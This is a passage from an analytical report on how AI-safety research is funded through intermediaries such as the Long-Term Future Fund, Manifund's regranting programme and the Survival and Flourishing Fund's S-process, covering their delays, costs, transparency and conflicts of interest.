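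He also reported average scores from an anonymous feedback form of 4.67 out of 5 for the application process overall and 4.58 for processing time. A minority could still have had a bad experience despite these high averages, and Parikh said that a few very slow applications made the general experience much worse.

### Part-time managers and open deadlines

When she stepped down as chair in 2023, Bergal said that the fund's structure couldn't handle its workload. Managers fitted the work around other jobs, had no line manager, and couldn't be counted on for fixed hours. When applications came in rounds, they could set aside a fortnight for each one, but rolling applications gave every applicant a separate deadline that somebody had to track.

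Bergal did much of that work. By default, only one manager evaluated each application, and she was the second reader. New managers needed more of her time than experienced ones, and turnover was high because good researchers wanted to get back to research. She thought the fund had changed from a lively discussion group into a "solitary grantmaking machine".

The collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders had been major donors to the field, made things worse from November 2022. More people applied, and each decision mattered more because less money was available. Some delays from this period had little to do with staff time. A pooled fund that depends on new donations can keep applicants waiting when it is unsure of its income. According to comments on *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*, the managers put roughly the bottom 40% of grants above their bar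 on hold because they didn't know how much money they would have. Zhang said they were holding some proposals until donations came in and trying to pass others to different funders.

Habryka thought it unfair to judge the fund on this period, since its volume had grown about fivefold in a year or two. Carey replied that a temporary surge excuses a couple of months but not eight months to two years, by which time a fund should have changed its systems. Carey's argument is stronger, because the managers had chosen to use rolling applications and Bergal was considering several remedies, including a full-time chair, a return to rounds and a switch to independent regrantors. She worked on hiring and left any larger restructuring to her successor.

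Adding staff would have been harder than it sounds, though. Bergal doubted that people doing good work in the field should spend their time on grantmaking, and admitted this made her a poor recruiter. In a reply to the *EA meta funding landscape report*, an outside study of funders, EA Funds accepted that it was still too slow but disputed the claim that hiring grantmakers was fairly straightforward. It argued that bad grant decisions do a lot of harm, partly because a weak evaluator attracts weak or dishonest applicants.

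### The complaint against the EA Infrastructure Fund

The best-documented case of delay comes from the EA Infrastructure Fund, a sister fund with the same leader and host, which makes grants to build up the effective altruism community. In autumn 2023 Igor, a mental health practitioner, asked the fund for money to support people in that community and wanted an answer by 24 November.

The events below come from his post and from replies by the fund's staff:

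- On 20 November the responsible manager, Tom Barnes, made an initial decision. He reached a final recommendation on 30 November, after the deadline.
- On 5 December the fund assured Igor of an update within days, and on 18 December it said it expected to decide that week.
- At the end of January it rejected the original proposal and expressed interest in a different version.
- On 4 March it was still waiting for legal advice on that version.

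Igor had stopped taking clients in the meantime. Parikh said he hadn't known this, and some commenters thought Igor was unwise to act on an expression of interest. Others pointed out that Igor couldn't ethically take on new patients and then drop them when the grant came through.

Both Parikh and Barnes apologised. Parikh said the communication had been worse than he would have liked but denied making firm promises. The December emails only partly support his denial, because the first was a plain assurance and the second a forecast. Barnes said he should have evaluated the application sooner and answered messages faster. He also said the fund had five part-time managers in the summer of 2023, then three, and by the end of the year only himself, with Parikh as acting chair. He doubted that the fund had had the equivalent of more than a quarter of one full-time employee over the previous three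 months.

Several people added similar stories, including one who had waited four months for the Long-Term Future Fund and got no reply to emails. A thread like this attracts unhappy applicants, so it is weak evidence of how common such cases were. One grantee who had also waited a long time did not blame the managers, and thought the staff were overworked and dealing with a difficult legal situation.

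Igor's case raised a real legal concern. A charity has to show that its grants serve the public, and Parikh didn't think the first proposal could show this. He later said it would have been better to reject the application outright. The staff meant well in trying to save it, but their attempt left the applicant uncertain for months.

### Delays that came from the host

The fund's managers could not control how long the host took. In November 2023, the trustees of EV UK, the British charity in the Effective Ventures group, decided to turn all the projects it sponsored into independent organisations (EV UK, 2023). EA Funds therefore had to leave, and in 2025 its leaders chose to join CEA, which was also leaving Effective Ventures.

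The joint announcement, *EA Funds and CEA are merging* (2025), explained why EA Funds didn't set up on its own. EA Funds had only two full-time employees and made grants in many countries under complicated rules. Parikh and two senior CEA staff, who wrote the announcement, doubted that EA Funds would do as well outside CEA, which had finance and legal teams. They acknowledged that the merger would concentrate power and that managers inside CEA might favour CEA's interests.

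The move stopped payments for two months while Effective Ventures shut down its grantmaking systems and CEA tested the replacements. The two charities processed no new recommendations from EA Funds from 1 June to 31 July 2025. *EA Funds grantmaking pause* (2025) gave 9 May as the last date to apply with a chance of being processed before the pause. Someone who applied the next day had to wait at least 83 days for processing to begin. At the illustrative loss of 3% a month, that wait alone would reduce a grant's value by about 8%.

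For many applicants the delay continued after the pause. In August 2025 EA Funds announced that, for operational reasons, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Infrastructure Fund would prioritize US charities with 501(c)(3) status and charities registered in Britain. Individuals and other bodies could still apply but were told to allow extra time. The Long-Term Future Fund had been most useful to these applicants, since larger funders already served many established charities. On the same web page, EA Funds still advertised a quick application, "usually granted within 21 days".

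### What donors could see

Donors to the fund could learn more about its grants than donors to most other intermediaries in this field could about theirs. A public database listed grants, and some payout reports explained them at length, so donors could read the managers' reasoning and disagree with it. *Long Term Future Fund March 2024 payout recommendations*, for example, described why managers had paid for a researcher's master's degree at Stanford. They thought he was good at setting his own direction, compared the degree with independent research, and noted that he might get less mentorship on AI alignment. The report also described what he had done with the grant, based on his own progress report.

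Bergal dropped the requirement to write detailed reports when applications grew, and let grantees keep their grants private. She thought making more good grants was worth the loss of information. The fund paid 327 grants in the 16 months to April 2023, and 52 grantees asked it not to report on theirs. Those grantees received $1.41 million, or about 12% of the money. The rest of the spending was open to inspection, a far larger share than at the Tactical Opportunities Fund.

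Readers can't tell from a published grant whether it worked. Bergal, who ran the fund, named several grants she thought had turned out very well, including early support for MATS, but her selection of successes isn't an evaluation of 820 grants. The reports also didn't establish whether managers favoured people they knew. One former manager had left because of work on the Effective Ventures board after FTX collapsed. She chose not to return because she had become sceptical of moving money mainly within existing social circles with relatively little supervision.

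Donors also had one notable outside review. *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators*, from Giving What We Can, a charity that advises people on where to give, rated the Long-Term Future Fund among the charity's top options for reducing global catastrophic risks. The charity decided to send the Long-Term Future Fund half the budget of its own new fund for such risks, partly because of the quality of the Long-Term Future Fund's applicants. However, Giving What We Can doesn't evaluate individual charities, and it later became the route through which EA Funds took all its donations, so the two organizations worked closely together.

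The host also carried out a legal and due diligence review of each recommendation. This protected donors against unlawful grants, but it also protected the host, whose interests weren't always the same as the donors'.

### Why the managers closed the fund

In August 2026 the managers stepped down together. Parikh (2026) gave his reasons in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, but warned that his colleagues might not share all of them. He wrote that other funders were now making many small grants for research, policy and career changes, and that the managers had work that seemed more valuable, such as Habryka's new platform, Lightcone Commons.

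Parikh's most important reason was that, although most of the fund's grants caused no difficulty for its host, CEA, a meaningful share of those he found most exciting did. He said some were legally complicated, such as grants to individuals, to companies, and for work close to policy or non-partisan advocacy, while others could have damaged the reputation of CEA or of effective altruism. Such grants took up a disproportionate amount of time, and over the years he found himself "shaping what I was willing to consider around CEA's operational realities".

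This loss doesn't show up in fees or waiting times. If a manager stops considering a certain kind of project, there is no rejection to count and perhaps no application either. In the first section's break-even formula, this would lower g, the gain from better choices. Parikh didn't estimate by how much, and nobody outside the fund could tell.

CEA's caution was reasonable, as Parikh said. If a grant went wrong, CEA would face the legal bill and the bad publicity, while most of the benefit of a good grant would go to the wider field. A host in that position will accept less risk than a donor who cares only about the work. Zhang had argued in late 2024 that donors needed the fund because it could tolerate controversy and support unusual projects that other funders avoided. Less than two years later, Parikh cited the difficulty of making such grants inside CEA as one reason for leaving.

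The other part of Zhang's case had also weakened by then. He had written that most major funders set their minimum grants in the hundreds of thousands of dollars, and that proposed replacements for the fund tended to fail early. By November 2026 BlueDot had made more rapid grants than the Long-Term Future Fund had ever made, though BlueDot's were much smaller.

The old managers kept control of three quarters of the remaining money, and the rest went to the successor fund. Parikh argued that donors had trusted particular managers, who should therefore direct most of what was left. Much of the managers' share was to go through the first round of grants at Lightcone Commons, which was decided by mid-November.

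Lightcone waived its fee to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, since Habryka was both a manager of the closing fund and the head of the platform. A commenter welcomed this but said the larger conflict was over who would receive the money, since in such a small field many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing. The commenter was right, and a fee waiver can't fix that problem. Handing all the money to a new team would have reduced this conflict, but it would also have given donors' money to people they had never chosen.

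The new team didn't inherit the old name either. Parikh thought the fund's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people, so a different team using the name would have started with a reputation it hadn't earned. The merger announcement had already told donors that a fund might change its name after a major change of staff, and that the Long-Term Future Fund was the most likely to do so.

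### The Transformative AI Fund

The successor, the Transformative AI Fund, opened on 11 August 2026 (Etherington 2026, *Transformative AI Fund*). Its head, Lowe Lundin, previously led AI grantmaking at Astralis, and Parikh advises the fund. It focuses on technical AI safety and AI governance and excludes most work on pandemics and nuclear weapons, which the old fund could support. According to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, grants are usually $10,000 to $150,000 and will rarely exceed $300,000. Applications are always open, and individuals can apply.

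The main change from the old model is that Lundin works on it full time, and at launch he was hiring a second full-time grantmaker. This addresses the problem Bergal diagnosed by making somebody clearly responsible for deadlines. It also loses some of what Parikh valued in managers who spent most of their week doing research or running organisations.

A fund with full-time staff has to grant more money to justify their cost. The new fund began with about $1 million, enough for roughly 24 grants of the old average size, which is about as many as the Long-Term Future Fund made in a month at its busiest. Two grantmakers at $200,000 each would cost 40% of that sum in a year. If the fund granted $5 million a year, they would cost 8% of the amount granted. Lundin hopes to raise several times the seed money, and whether the new arrangement is expensive will depend on whether he does.

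The new fund still depends on CEA, so it could face the same legal and reputational limits. Parikh says the unusual grants remain within the fund's scope and that CEA is improving its procedures. At launch, the fund declined to promise a response time until it was confident it could meet one, and warned that the first few months would be slower. This was more candid than the 21-day response time advertised earlier, but it leaves applicants without a date to plan around.

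Lundin has promised quarterly reports that give response times, break down the grants and explain a representative selection of them. The first is due before the end of 2026. Private grants will stay out of the public database but will count in the totals. Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* states that the charity's favourable 2023 verdict doesn't apply to the new fund, which the charity expects to evaluate in early 2027, once there are enough grants to review.

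## Manifund and the regranting model: budgets for individual experts

When the Long-Term Future Fund's application queue grew too long, Asya Bergal considered switching to independent regrantors. Manifund has run a regranting programme in AI safety every year since 2023. It credits the idea to the FTX Future Fund, which tried it on a much larger scale in 2022.

### The FTX Future Fund's trial

The Future Fund was part of the FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of the FTX exchange. Its *Announcing the Future Fund's regranting program* (2022) described a first group of 21 regrantors who had about six months to spend their budgets. The regrantors had to come up with their own ideas and deal with grantees themselves. The fund's staff would screen each recommendation for possible harm, conflicts of interest and consistency with the fund's charitable status, and then pay the grantee.

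In April the programme grew to more than 100 regrantors, with budgets from $100,000 to a few million dollars. Another 50 or more people could recommend grants but had no budget, and the fund assigned people to the two groups partly at random. The fund set aside over $100 million for the programme. FTX Future Fund (2022) reported that by mid-June regrantors had made 168 grants and investments worth about $31 million. The average was about $185,000, but 11 large grants accounted for roughly $23 million and the 110 smallest for about $2 million.

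The staff preferred regranting to everything else they had tried. They thought they wouldn't otherwise have known about most of the projects, and they usually approved recommendations within 72 hours. One regrantor read a law student's paper on the Biological Weapons Convention and offered to fund him to work on biosecurity. The fund approved the grant within a day, in time for him to choose it over a law firm's offer.

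Regranting also took less than half as much staff time per dollar as the fund's open call, which drew over 1,700 applications and funded 69. That comparison doesn't include the regrantors' time. The fund paid them for the volume and quality of their grants, partly according to whether it later funded the same projects itself.

Staff said they would probably have been happy to make about 80% of the grants, by value, without deferring much to the regrantor. This suggests that regrantors contributed mainly by finding projects, since staff could mostly see a project's merit once someone pointed it out. But 11 grants made up about three quarters of the money, so we can infer little from the 80% figure about the other 157.

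More than half of the regrantors had made no grants by June. The fund planned a systematic review after the trial ended in the autumn, but FTX collapsed in November, and its bankruptcy estate later tried to recover some of the money. The case for the programme therefore rests on less than four months of results, judged by the people who ran it.

### From budget to payment

Manifund began in 2023 with about $2 million. For 2025 it had raised $2.25 million by the time it announced its first ten regrantors, each with a budget of at least $100,000, according to Manifund (2025). A regrant usually goes like this:

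1. Manifund chooses a regrantor and assigns a budget. It looks for good judgement about people, useful contacts and at least five hours a month to spare. Donors can support the whole programme, add to one regrantor's budget or nominate somebody new.
2. The regrantor finds a project, either among the public proposals on Manifund's site or by asking someone to apply.
3. The regrantor commits the money and writes a public explanation. The site shows both parties' names, the project description and the amount.
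4. Manifund reviews the grant.
5. The grantee signs an agreement and Manifund sends the money. When a grant is urgent, this can happen less than a week after the recommendation.

The review in step 4 is mainly about eligibility. Manifund can pay registered charities and individuals, and sometimes companies after due diligence, but it can't fund political campaigns. It may veto any grant but says it will strongly defer to the regrantor's judgement. Regrantors can fund their own projects, though Manifund looks at those more closely.

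Manifund leaves it to the regrantor to judge whether the research is promising, whether the budget is sensible and whether another funder would have paid. Unlike the Future Fund's rules, Manifund's don't include a separate test for possible harm, although the veto could cover it.

Manifund asks donors to contribute 5% to its operating budget. A $2 million programme would bring in $100,000, enough to pay half of one employee at the $200,000 assumed earlier. If 13 regrantors each spend five hours a month, their time adds a further cost of $78,000 a year (780 hours at an assumed $100 an hour), almost 4% of the $2 million they gave in the 2025 programme.

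Speed was once a clearer advantage for regranting than it is now. BlueDot says it takes five days on average to decide on rapid grants of up to $20,000. In Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its AI safety work described approving a $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation. A typical Coefficient grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator, so its process is closer to Manifund's than it used to be.

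### Where the money has gone

In July 2026 Manifund's public dashboard, *Where regrantors give*, showed that 22 regrantors had made 331 grants, totalling $5.1 million, to 201 projects. The average grant was about $15,400, a twelfth of the Future Fund's average. The average per project was higher, about $25,400, because several regrantors often back the same project. Most grants are smaller than the average. The 146 grants in the 2025 programme, which ran into mid-2026, had a median of about $6,500.

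The money was more concentrated than those averages suggest. Ten grants of $50,000 or more made up about 42% of the $2 million given in the 2025 programme. Two regrantors, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and Joel Becker, then at the evaluation group METR, gave about 40% between them. Three of the first ten people announced as regrantors don't appear in the list of grants. They may have withdrawn, but a fund with employed grantmakers would have reassigned their work.

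Manifund tells regrantors that good grants are often small, fast and local, meaning that the regrantor knows of a project that larger funders have missed. Yet a quarter of the 2025 programme's money went to Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to superintelligent AI, and Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong. Both were already well known in the field. Their backers said Forethought was somewhat short of money and Lightcone had trouble getting funding from the usual funders. These are reasonable grounds for a grant, but a donor who agreed with them could have given to either group directly.

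### The Timaeus calculation

Manifund's main evidence for its judgement is a grant from August 2023. Jesse Hoogland and his colleagues wanted to explore developmental interpretability, which tries to understand AI models by studying how structure forms inside them during training. Four regrantors, led by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, gave $143,200, and the project became a research organization called Timaeus. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave it $455,000 later that year, and Coefficient gave it $3.5 million in 2025. In June 2026 Timaeus announced that it was merging into Resolution, a new organization that also recruited from the UK government's AI Security Institute. Coefficient gave Resolution $160 million, its largest AI safety grant.

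Manifund (2026) asked what the early grants would be worth if Timaeus had been a start-up:

- Timaeus gets credit for 20% of Resolution's grant: 0.20 × $160 million = $32 million.
- Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023: $32 million ÷ $599,700 ≈ 53.
- The regrants grow by the same multiple: $143,200 × 53.4 ≈ $7.6 million.

Manifund's whole regranting budget to that point was $5.2 million, so it concluded that this one investment would more than repay the programme. In this calculation, the regrantors supplied 24% of the money Timaeus raised in 2023, so they get 24% of Timaeus's 20%, or about 4.8% of Resolution's grant.

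Changing one assumption at a time gives quite different answers:

| Change to the calculation | Value of the regrants |
|---|---|
| None | $7.6 million |
| Timaeus gets 50% of the credit | $19.1 million |
| Timaeus gets 5% of the credit | $1.9 million |
| Only the guaranteed part of the grant counts | $5.16 million |
| Each later year's funding dilutes earlier backers by 20% | $3.9 million |
| The regrants only brought the work forward by four months | $3.6 million |

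Manifund presented the 20% share as conservative. Four of the seven founders named in Resolution's launch announcement came from Timaeus, which would support a share of half or more. But Coefficient didn't mention Timaeus and described its grant as support for a new organization led by Geoffrey Irving, who came from the AI Security Institute. If Irving was the main reason for the grant, even 20% could be too high. The regrants repay the budget only if Timaeus's share is above about 14%.

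The size of Resolution's grant is also less certain than Manifund's calculation implies. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that $108 million is the base and the other $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. If only the base is counted, the regrants come to just under $5.2 million.

Dilution makes a larger difference. A start-up issues new shares in each funding round, so its first investors own a smaller percentage of the company. Manifund assumed that each year Timaeus sold the same percentage of its "impact equity", an imaginary stake in the good it does. If that was 20%, three more years of fundraising would leave the 2023 backers with 0.8³, or 51%, of their original stake.

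Manifund also treated all donations in a single year as one round, so the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $455,000 would also have grown 53-fold, to about $24 million, even though it came later. Donors therefore get no extra credit under this method for giving first, which is what Manifund most wants to reward.

It is harder to say what would have happened without the regrantors. In *What makes a good "regrant"?*, Manifund's review of its own programme, Richardson (2025) thought Timaeus would probably have received its later funding anyway, but with a delay of several months. Hoogland said the money let the group start months earlier, and he was fairly sure that the regrantors' public support helped it win later grants. The last row of the table counts only a four-month head start. At the illustrative loss of 3% a month, a four-month delay would have lost about 11% of the $32 million credited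 to Timaeus. That 11% is still 25 times what the regrantors gave.

These figures all use money raised as a stand-in for impact. Resolution's founders say that all their research bets could fail. If they did, Coefficient would have spent $160 million and the regrants would still show a 53-fold return. A regrantor can also score well on this measure by guessing what Coefficient will like in three years, though regrantors are supposed to find what Coefficient misses.

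Manifund chose Timaeus as its example after seeing how the grant turned out. This would be a more serious problem if it had ignored the other 200 projects, but it compared the return with the cost of the entire programme, which is the right comparison for a funder that expects most of its grants to achieve little. However, the result depends entirely on one uncertain estimate. The regrantors made a very good grant, but Manifund hasn't shown that its value covered the cost of the rest.

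### Other successes and three poor fits

Some of Manifund's smaller successes make a better case for regranting. In October 2023 Becker spent $7,200 on five weeks of work by Rob Long, an AI consciousness researcher who would otherwise have been applying for jobs. Long went on to found Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million. Neuronpedia, a set of tools for examining the inner workings of AI models, got its first funding from a $2,500 regrant, and researchers at DeepMind and Anthropic now use it. Both grants were far too small for a large foundation to process economically.

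Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, is a weaker example. Three regrantors gave it $335,000 in the second half of 2023, after Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had already given about $2 million. The regrants were about 14% of its early funding. Manifund (2026) lists Apollo among its greatest successes but concedes that this makes the grant less exciting.

Richardson's review also named three regrants that weren't good fits for the programme:

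- Leopold Aschenbrenner gave $200,000 to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, to pilot a new benchmark. The details were confidential, Epoch already had large funders, and Richardson worried that the benchmark might speed up AI development.
- Dan Hendrycks gave $250,000 to a publication at the Center for AI Safety, which he runs. Richardson thought a donor who valued that work could simply have given to the center.
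- Adam Gleave gave $100,000 to SaferAI, a French policy group. Richardson thought its leaders might be too inexperienced for its rate of growth. Gleave stood by the grant, partly because the group couldn't take Open Philanthropy's money.

These grants were large sums from single, very busy regrantors to established groups with other funders. Austin Chen, Manifund's founder, stressed that they weren't necessarily bad. Hendrycks objected to being included because the publication was only weeks old. He pointed to one of his earlier regrants, which had similar features and produced a widely used test of dangerous knowledge in AI models. Manifund now counts that grant among its successes.

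The three grants total $550,000, nearly a fifth of the roughly $3.1 million that regrantors had given before the 2025 programme. Few funders publish this kind of criticism of their own recent grants. Manifund still hoped to recruit the regrantors who made these grants, Aschenbrenner, Hendrycks and Gleave, for its next programme (Manifund, 2026).

### Part-time and professional grantmakers

Manifund argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000. This is because anyone who has worked in the field for a few years knows a handful of promising people whom no foundation has heard of, whereas a full-time grantmaker runs out of such easy finds and has to keep searching. Manifund also thinks it can add regrantors more easily than a foundation can hire and train staff, and that regranting prepares people for other work in AI safety.

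The cost figures support this for small grants. Manifund's staff of about two handled roughly 167 projects in the first ten months of 2026. At $200,000 a year per person, that is about $2,000 per project, compared with $65,000 per grant at Coefficient. The project count includes projects that donors funded without a regrantor, and the cost excludes regrantors' time, but neither comes close to explaining the gap.

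However, the argument about the first $100,000 assumes that regrantors will spend it. Over half of the Future Fund's regrantors hadn't made a grant when it reported, and the people with the best contacts often have the least time. *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor* describes one regrantor's search for projects that other funders might miss because they were too small, too political or too little known. The regrantor avoided obvious ideas that somebody else would probably fund, as well as grants that required judging between competing research agendas. That account suggests that part-time regrantors are most useful where knowing the person matters more than a long investigation.

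Independent decisions carry a risk that professional teams usually reduce by having a second person approve each grant. Manifund regards solo decisions as an advantage, since a committee may reject an unusual idea that one expert understands. But a harmful idea also needs only one supporter. Suppose each of 13 regrantors has a 5% chance of mistakenly backing a particular harmful project. If they judge it independently, the chance that at least one of them does is

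1 − 0.95¹³ ≈ 49%.

With 35 regrantors, the number in Manifund's more ambitious plan for 2026, the figure is 83%. These figures are too high because real regrantors read each other's comments and don't all see every project. But Manifund's veto still becomes more important as the programme grows, and strong deference is riskier with 35 regrantors than with 13.

The two models also overlap more than the argument implies. Manifund invited Aidan O'Gara to be a regrantor in 2025 although he already made grants at Longview, because Longview rarely considers grants below $200,000 and might not want to endorse some of his choices publicly. For 2026, Manifund wants more professionals from Coefficient, Longview and Macroscopic as regrantors. A foundation's employee may well know of good projects that are too small for the foundation to process, and a regranting budget can fund them with little overhead.

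### Public reasons and private connections

Donors to Manifund's programme can see who made each grant, how much they gave and usually why. *Why I funded PIBBSS*, for example, explains a $25,000 grant to a research programme. The regrantor argued that the programme mainly supported basic research that might rarely pay off but could be critical if more conventional safety methods failed. Other donors can dispute that reasoning or check it against the results a few years later. The Future Fund, by contrast, chose not to publish even its list of regrantors.

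The amount of explanation given for each grant varies. The dashboard quotes several sentences from Nanda on his $200,000 grant for Forethought but nothing from Lauren Mangla on her $30,000 grant for research into cooperation between AI systems that never interact. Grantees' reporting can also be inconsistent. In August 2026, Hoogland closed a second Timaeus project on the site with a final report, more than a year after the funded work had stopped.

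Openness also has drawbacks for regrantors. Moderators at Manifund have had to remove requests for money from Nanda's public profile. A regrantor who expects this kind of attention might reasonably prefer the Future Fund's secrecy.

Manifund hopes that public records will direct more money to people with good judgement. Successful regrantors can receive larger budgets, and those who do badly should presumably get less. So far, the records have mainly led to larger budgets. Manifund says it would welcome back practically all its past regrantors, so nobody seems to have lost a budget because of a poor record. It may also be too early to judge regrantors' records. Timaeus took three years to look exceptional, and in that time a regrantor with poor judgement could have spent several annual budgets.

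Conflicts of interest are harder to deal with, because a regrantor's private knowledge often comes from a personal or professional relationship with the grantee. Hubinger had mentored Hoogland at MATS, and Ryan Kidd, another of the four early backers of Timaeus, now runs MATS. Richardson saw relying on Hubinger's connection as the ideal use of regranting, since Hubinger knew things about Hoogland that an outside donor couldn't. Manifund would even rather Hubinger fund his former students than MATS itself, which already has money and visibility.

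This is a sensible way to find talent, but it leaves people without such contacts at a disadvantage. It also produces a fairly closed circle, in which some grantees become regrantors. Hubinger and others funded Apollo, whose chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, became a regrantor in 2025. Tamay Besiroglu, then at Epoch, also became a regrantor after a grant from Aschenbrenner. Hoogland and Long are on the list of regrantors for 2026. Rachel Weinberg, who also backed Timaeus, was Manifund's founding engineer and is married to Chen.

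Manifund discloses most of these ties, and some regrantors add their own notes. Disclosure lets donors give less weight to a grant they distrust, but it doesn't stop the payment. A reviewer with no connection to either party would be a stronger check, at least for the larger grants, but reviewing a $6,500 grant could easily cost more than the harm it prevented.

Manifund's openness also excludes some projects. An investigation of a company's security, for example, might fail if everyone could read about it beforehand. In its rules, Manifund advises people to seek grants that can't be public from the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund or Open Philanthropy. The Long-Term Future Fund has since closed, and Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient, makes few grants of Manifund's usual size. Making exceptions isn't a good answer, because other donors can't assess a grant whose details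 are secret. For Epoch's benchmark, Manifund published the grant but not the details those donors would have needed.

### Regrantors who bring their own money

Until recently, regrantors spent only other people's money. Many of the best worked at AI companies and had good judgement but little cash, because their wealth was in shares they couldn't sell. For 2026, Manifund proposed that such people pay part of their own regranting budgets. Manifund also invites people with at least $50,000 to give to become fully self-funded regrantors.

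Sharing the cost should make regrantors more careful. If half of a $100,000 budget is the regrantor's own money, a wasted $20,000 grant uses up $10,000 that they could have given to something else. In Diamond's terms, this reduces the cost of keeping the intermediary honest, because the person choosing the grants loses money when they choose badly. The effect is weaker if the money is already in a donor-advised fund, since the regrantor can't take it back for personal use.

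But sharing the cost also makes it cheaper for regrantors to fund their favourite projects. A regrantor who would have given $20,000 to a former colleague can now do it for $10,000, with outside donors paying the rest. Outside donors gain only if the regrantor's judgement is good enough to outweigh this temptation. They would be better protected if regrantors had to pay the whole cost of any grant to a close associate.

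When a regrantor supplies the whole budget, this problem disappears because the regrantor is also the donor. Manifund then does much of the work of a fiscal sponsor, so the donor can support individuals and young groups that a donor-advised fund usually can't pay directly. The donor may also find projects through the site and other regrantors, but doesn't rely on anyone else to choose them.

Self-funded regrantors can make loans and investments as well as grants. The manager of the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund has used Manifund to invest $400,000 in the company Equistamp and lend $400,000 to the software group Ink & Switch. Loan repayments and proceeds from selling stakes normally return to the regrantor's Manifund account, where they can fund more projects. This rewards good judgement with real money, unlike the imaginary equity in Timaeus. It could also draw regrantors towards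 companies, since a charity doing equally valuable work wouldn't return any money.

The regrantors most able to pay will often be employees of the companies whose products AI safety groups examine. Hubinger and Tristan Hume, both of Anthropic, were among Apollo's early backers, and Apollo has since tested Anthropic's models before release. The grants were public, and nothing suggests they affected the tests. Still, a group that depends on several Anthropic shareholders might hesitate to publish results that could lower the company's value. Astralis avoids the problem by refusing money from employees of major AI companies, but the same rule would exclude many of the people Manifund most wants as regrantors.

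## The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons: several funders sharing evaluators

Manifund's regrantors each decide alone, and other donors can read their reasons afterwards. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), several evaluators judge the same applications and debate them before the funder commits to the grants. The main funder is Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype. SFF's method is called the S-process, and in July 2026 Oliver Habryka built Lightcone Commons on it for a wider group of donors.

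The S in "S-process" stands for "simulation". According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), Tallinn developed the method with Habryka and the AI researcher Andrew Critch. SFF recommended $34.33 million in grants in its 2025 round, far more than the $10 million to $20 million it had forecast.

### From value curves to grants

A round works roughly like this:

1. The funders agree on a set of evaluators, whom SFF calls recommenders. The original design had six, and the 2025 round had twelve.
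2. Each evaluator draws a curve for every application they assess. It shows how much good the next dollar would do at each size of grant.
3. Software calculates how each evaluator would spend any given budget.
4. Each funder draws similar curves for the evaluators, which show how much the funder values the next dollar spent on each one's advice.
5. Evaluators and funders discuss the applications over several meetings and revise their curves, while the software shows how each revision would change the grants.
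6. The funder makes final adjustments and decides what to pay.

The calculation in step 3 is easiest to follow with straight-line curves. Let v be the value of a project's first dollar and L the amount beyond which more money would be useless. When the project already has x dollars, the next one is worth

v(1 − x/L).

The software gives each dollar to whichever project would gain most from it. Suppose an evaluator has $400,000 to allocate. Project P's first dollar scores 10, and Project Q's first dollar scores 6. Each project's score falls steadily as it receives money, reaching zero at the most it could use, which is $400,000 for P and $300,000 for Q. P gets the first $160,000, which brings its score down to 6, the same as Q's. The two then share the rest, and P ends up with about $267,000 and Q with about $133,000.

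An evaluator's guess about L can matter as much as their opinion of the work. If Q persuades the evaluator that it could use $600,000, its grant rises to about $171,000, although nobody thinks better of the project. An evaluator can bend the curve to prevent this, but has to notice the problem first. *SFF is very suboptimal*, a 2026 post by an evaluator whom other users call Zach, describes the opposite error, in which an experienced colleague's curves initially implied that no applicant could use more than $1.7 million. The colleague raised the limit for some applicants after Zach objected.

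A project doesn't need majority support in this system. It needs one evaluator who rates it highly and whom a funder trusts. The results of the 2025 round, in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, show how far opinions differed. Six evaluators worked on a Main Track and three each on tracks concerned with freedom and fairness. SFF also simulated an extra evaluator by averaging everyone's curves. The amounts are in thousands of dollars:

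| Organization | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Average evaluator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | 46 | 1,561 | 0 | 0 | 1,607 |
| SecureBio | 754 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 754 |
| FAR AI | 63 | 10 | 170 | 676 | 919 |
| Palisade Research | 477 | 441 | 0 | 216 | 1,133 |

A group that gave a project nothing didn't necessarily dislike it, because the group's budget may have run out first. But a committee that voted on each grant might well have turned down MIRI or SecureBio.

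Tallinn also used his freedom to choose which evaluators to follow. SFF had expected the three Freedom Track evaluators to direct $2 million to $4 million, but they directed $13.99 million. The Fairness Track evaluators had the same forecast and directed $1.8 million. This flexibility makes the results hard to predict. Zach complained that even evaluators had little idea how much an applicant would receive, because the funder sets the budgets at the end.

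### Splitting the bill

Tallinn was the only funder in 2025, so there were no costs to divide among funders. Lightcone Commons has several funders, and when more than one wants to support a project, they share its cost in proportion to their total budgets.

Suppose funder A has $6 million and would give a project up to $100,000, while funder B has $3 million and would give it up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 two to one, so A pays $66,667 and B pays $33,333. B pays the remaining $50,000. The project gets $150,000, and each funder pays less than it was willing to.

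Each funder could pay even less by hiding its interest:

| | A pays | B pays | Project receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both report honestly | $66,667 | $83,333 | $150,000 |
| A hides its interest | $0 | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| B hides its interest, then gives $50,000 privately | $100,000 | $50,000 | $150,000 |
| Both hide their interest | $0 | $0 | $0 |

This is a free-rider problem. Each funder gains by holding back if the other pays, but if both hold back, the project gets nothing. B could also understate its budget. If it declared $1 million and gave the rest elsewhere, its share of the first $100,000 would fall from $33,333 to $14,286.

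The platform relies mostly on openness to prevent this. When one funder changes its budget or priorities, the others can respond, and the round closes only when all of them approve. If they keep reacting to each other's changes without settling, Habryka can broker a compromise or remove a funder. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that people can game the system but thinks it would be obvious if they did. He has been an SFF evaluator four times and joined the new platform's first round.

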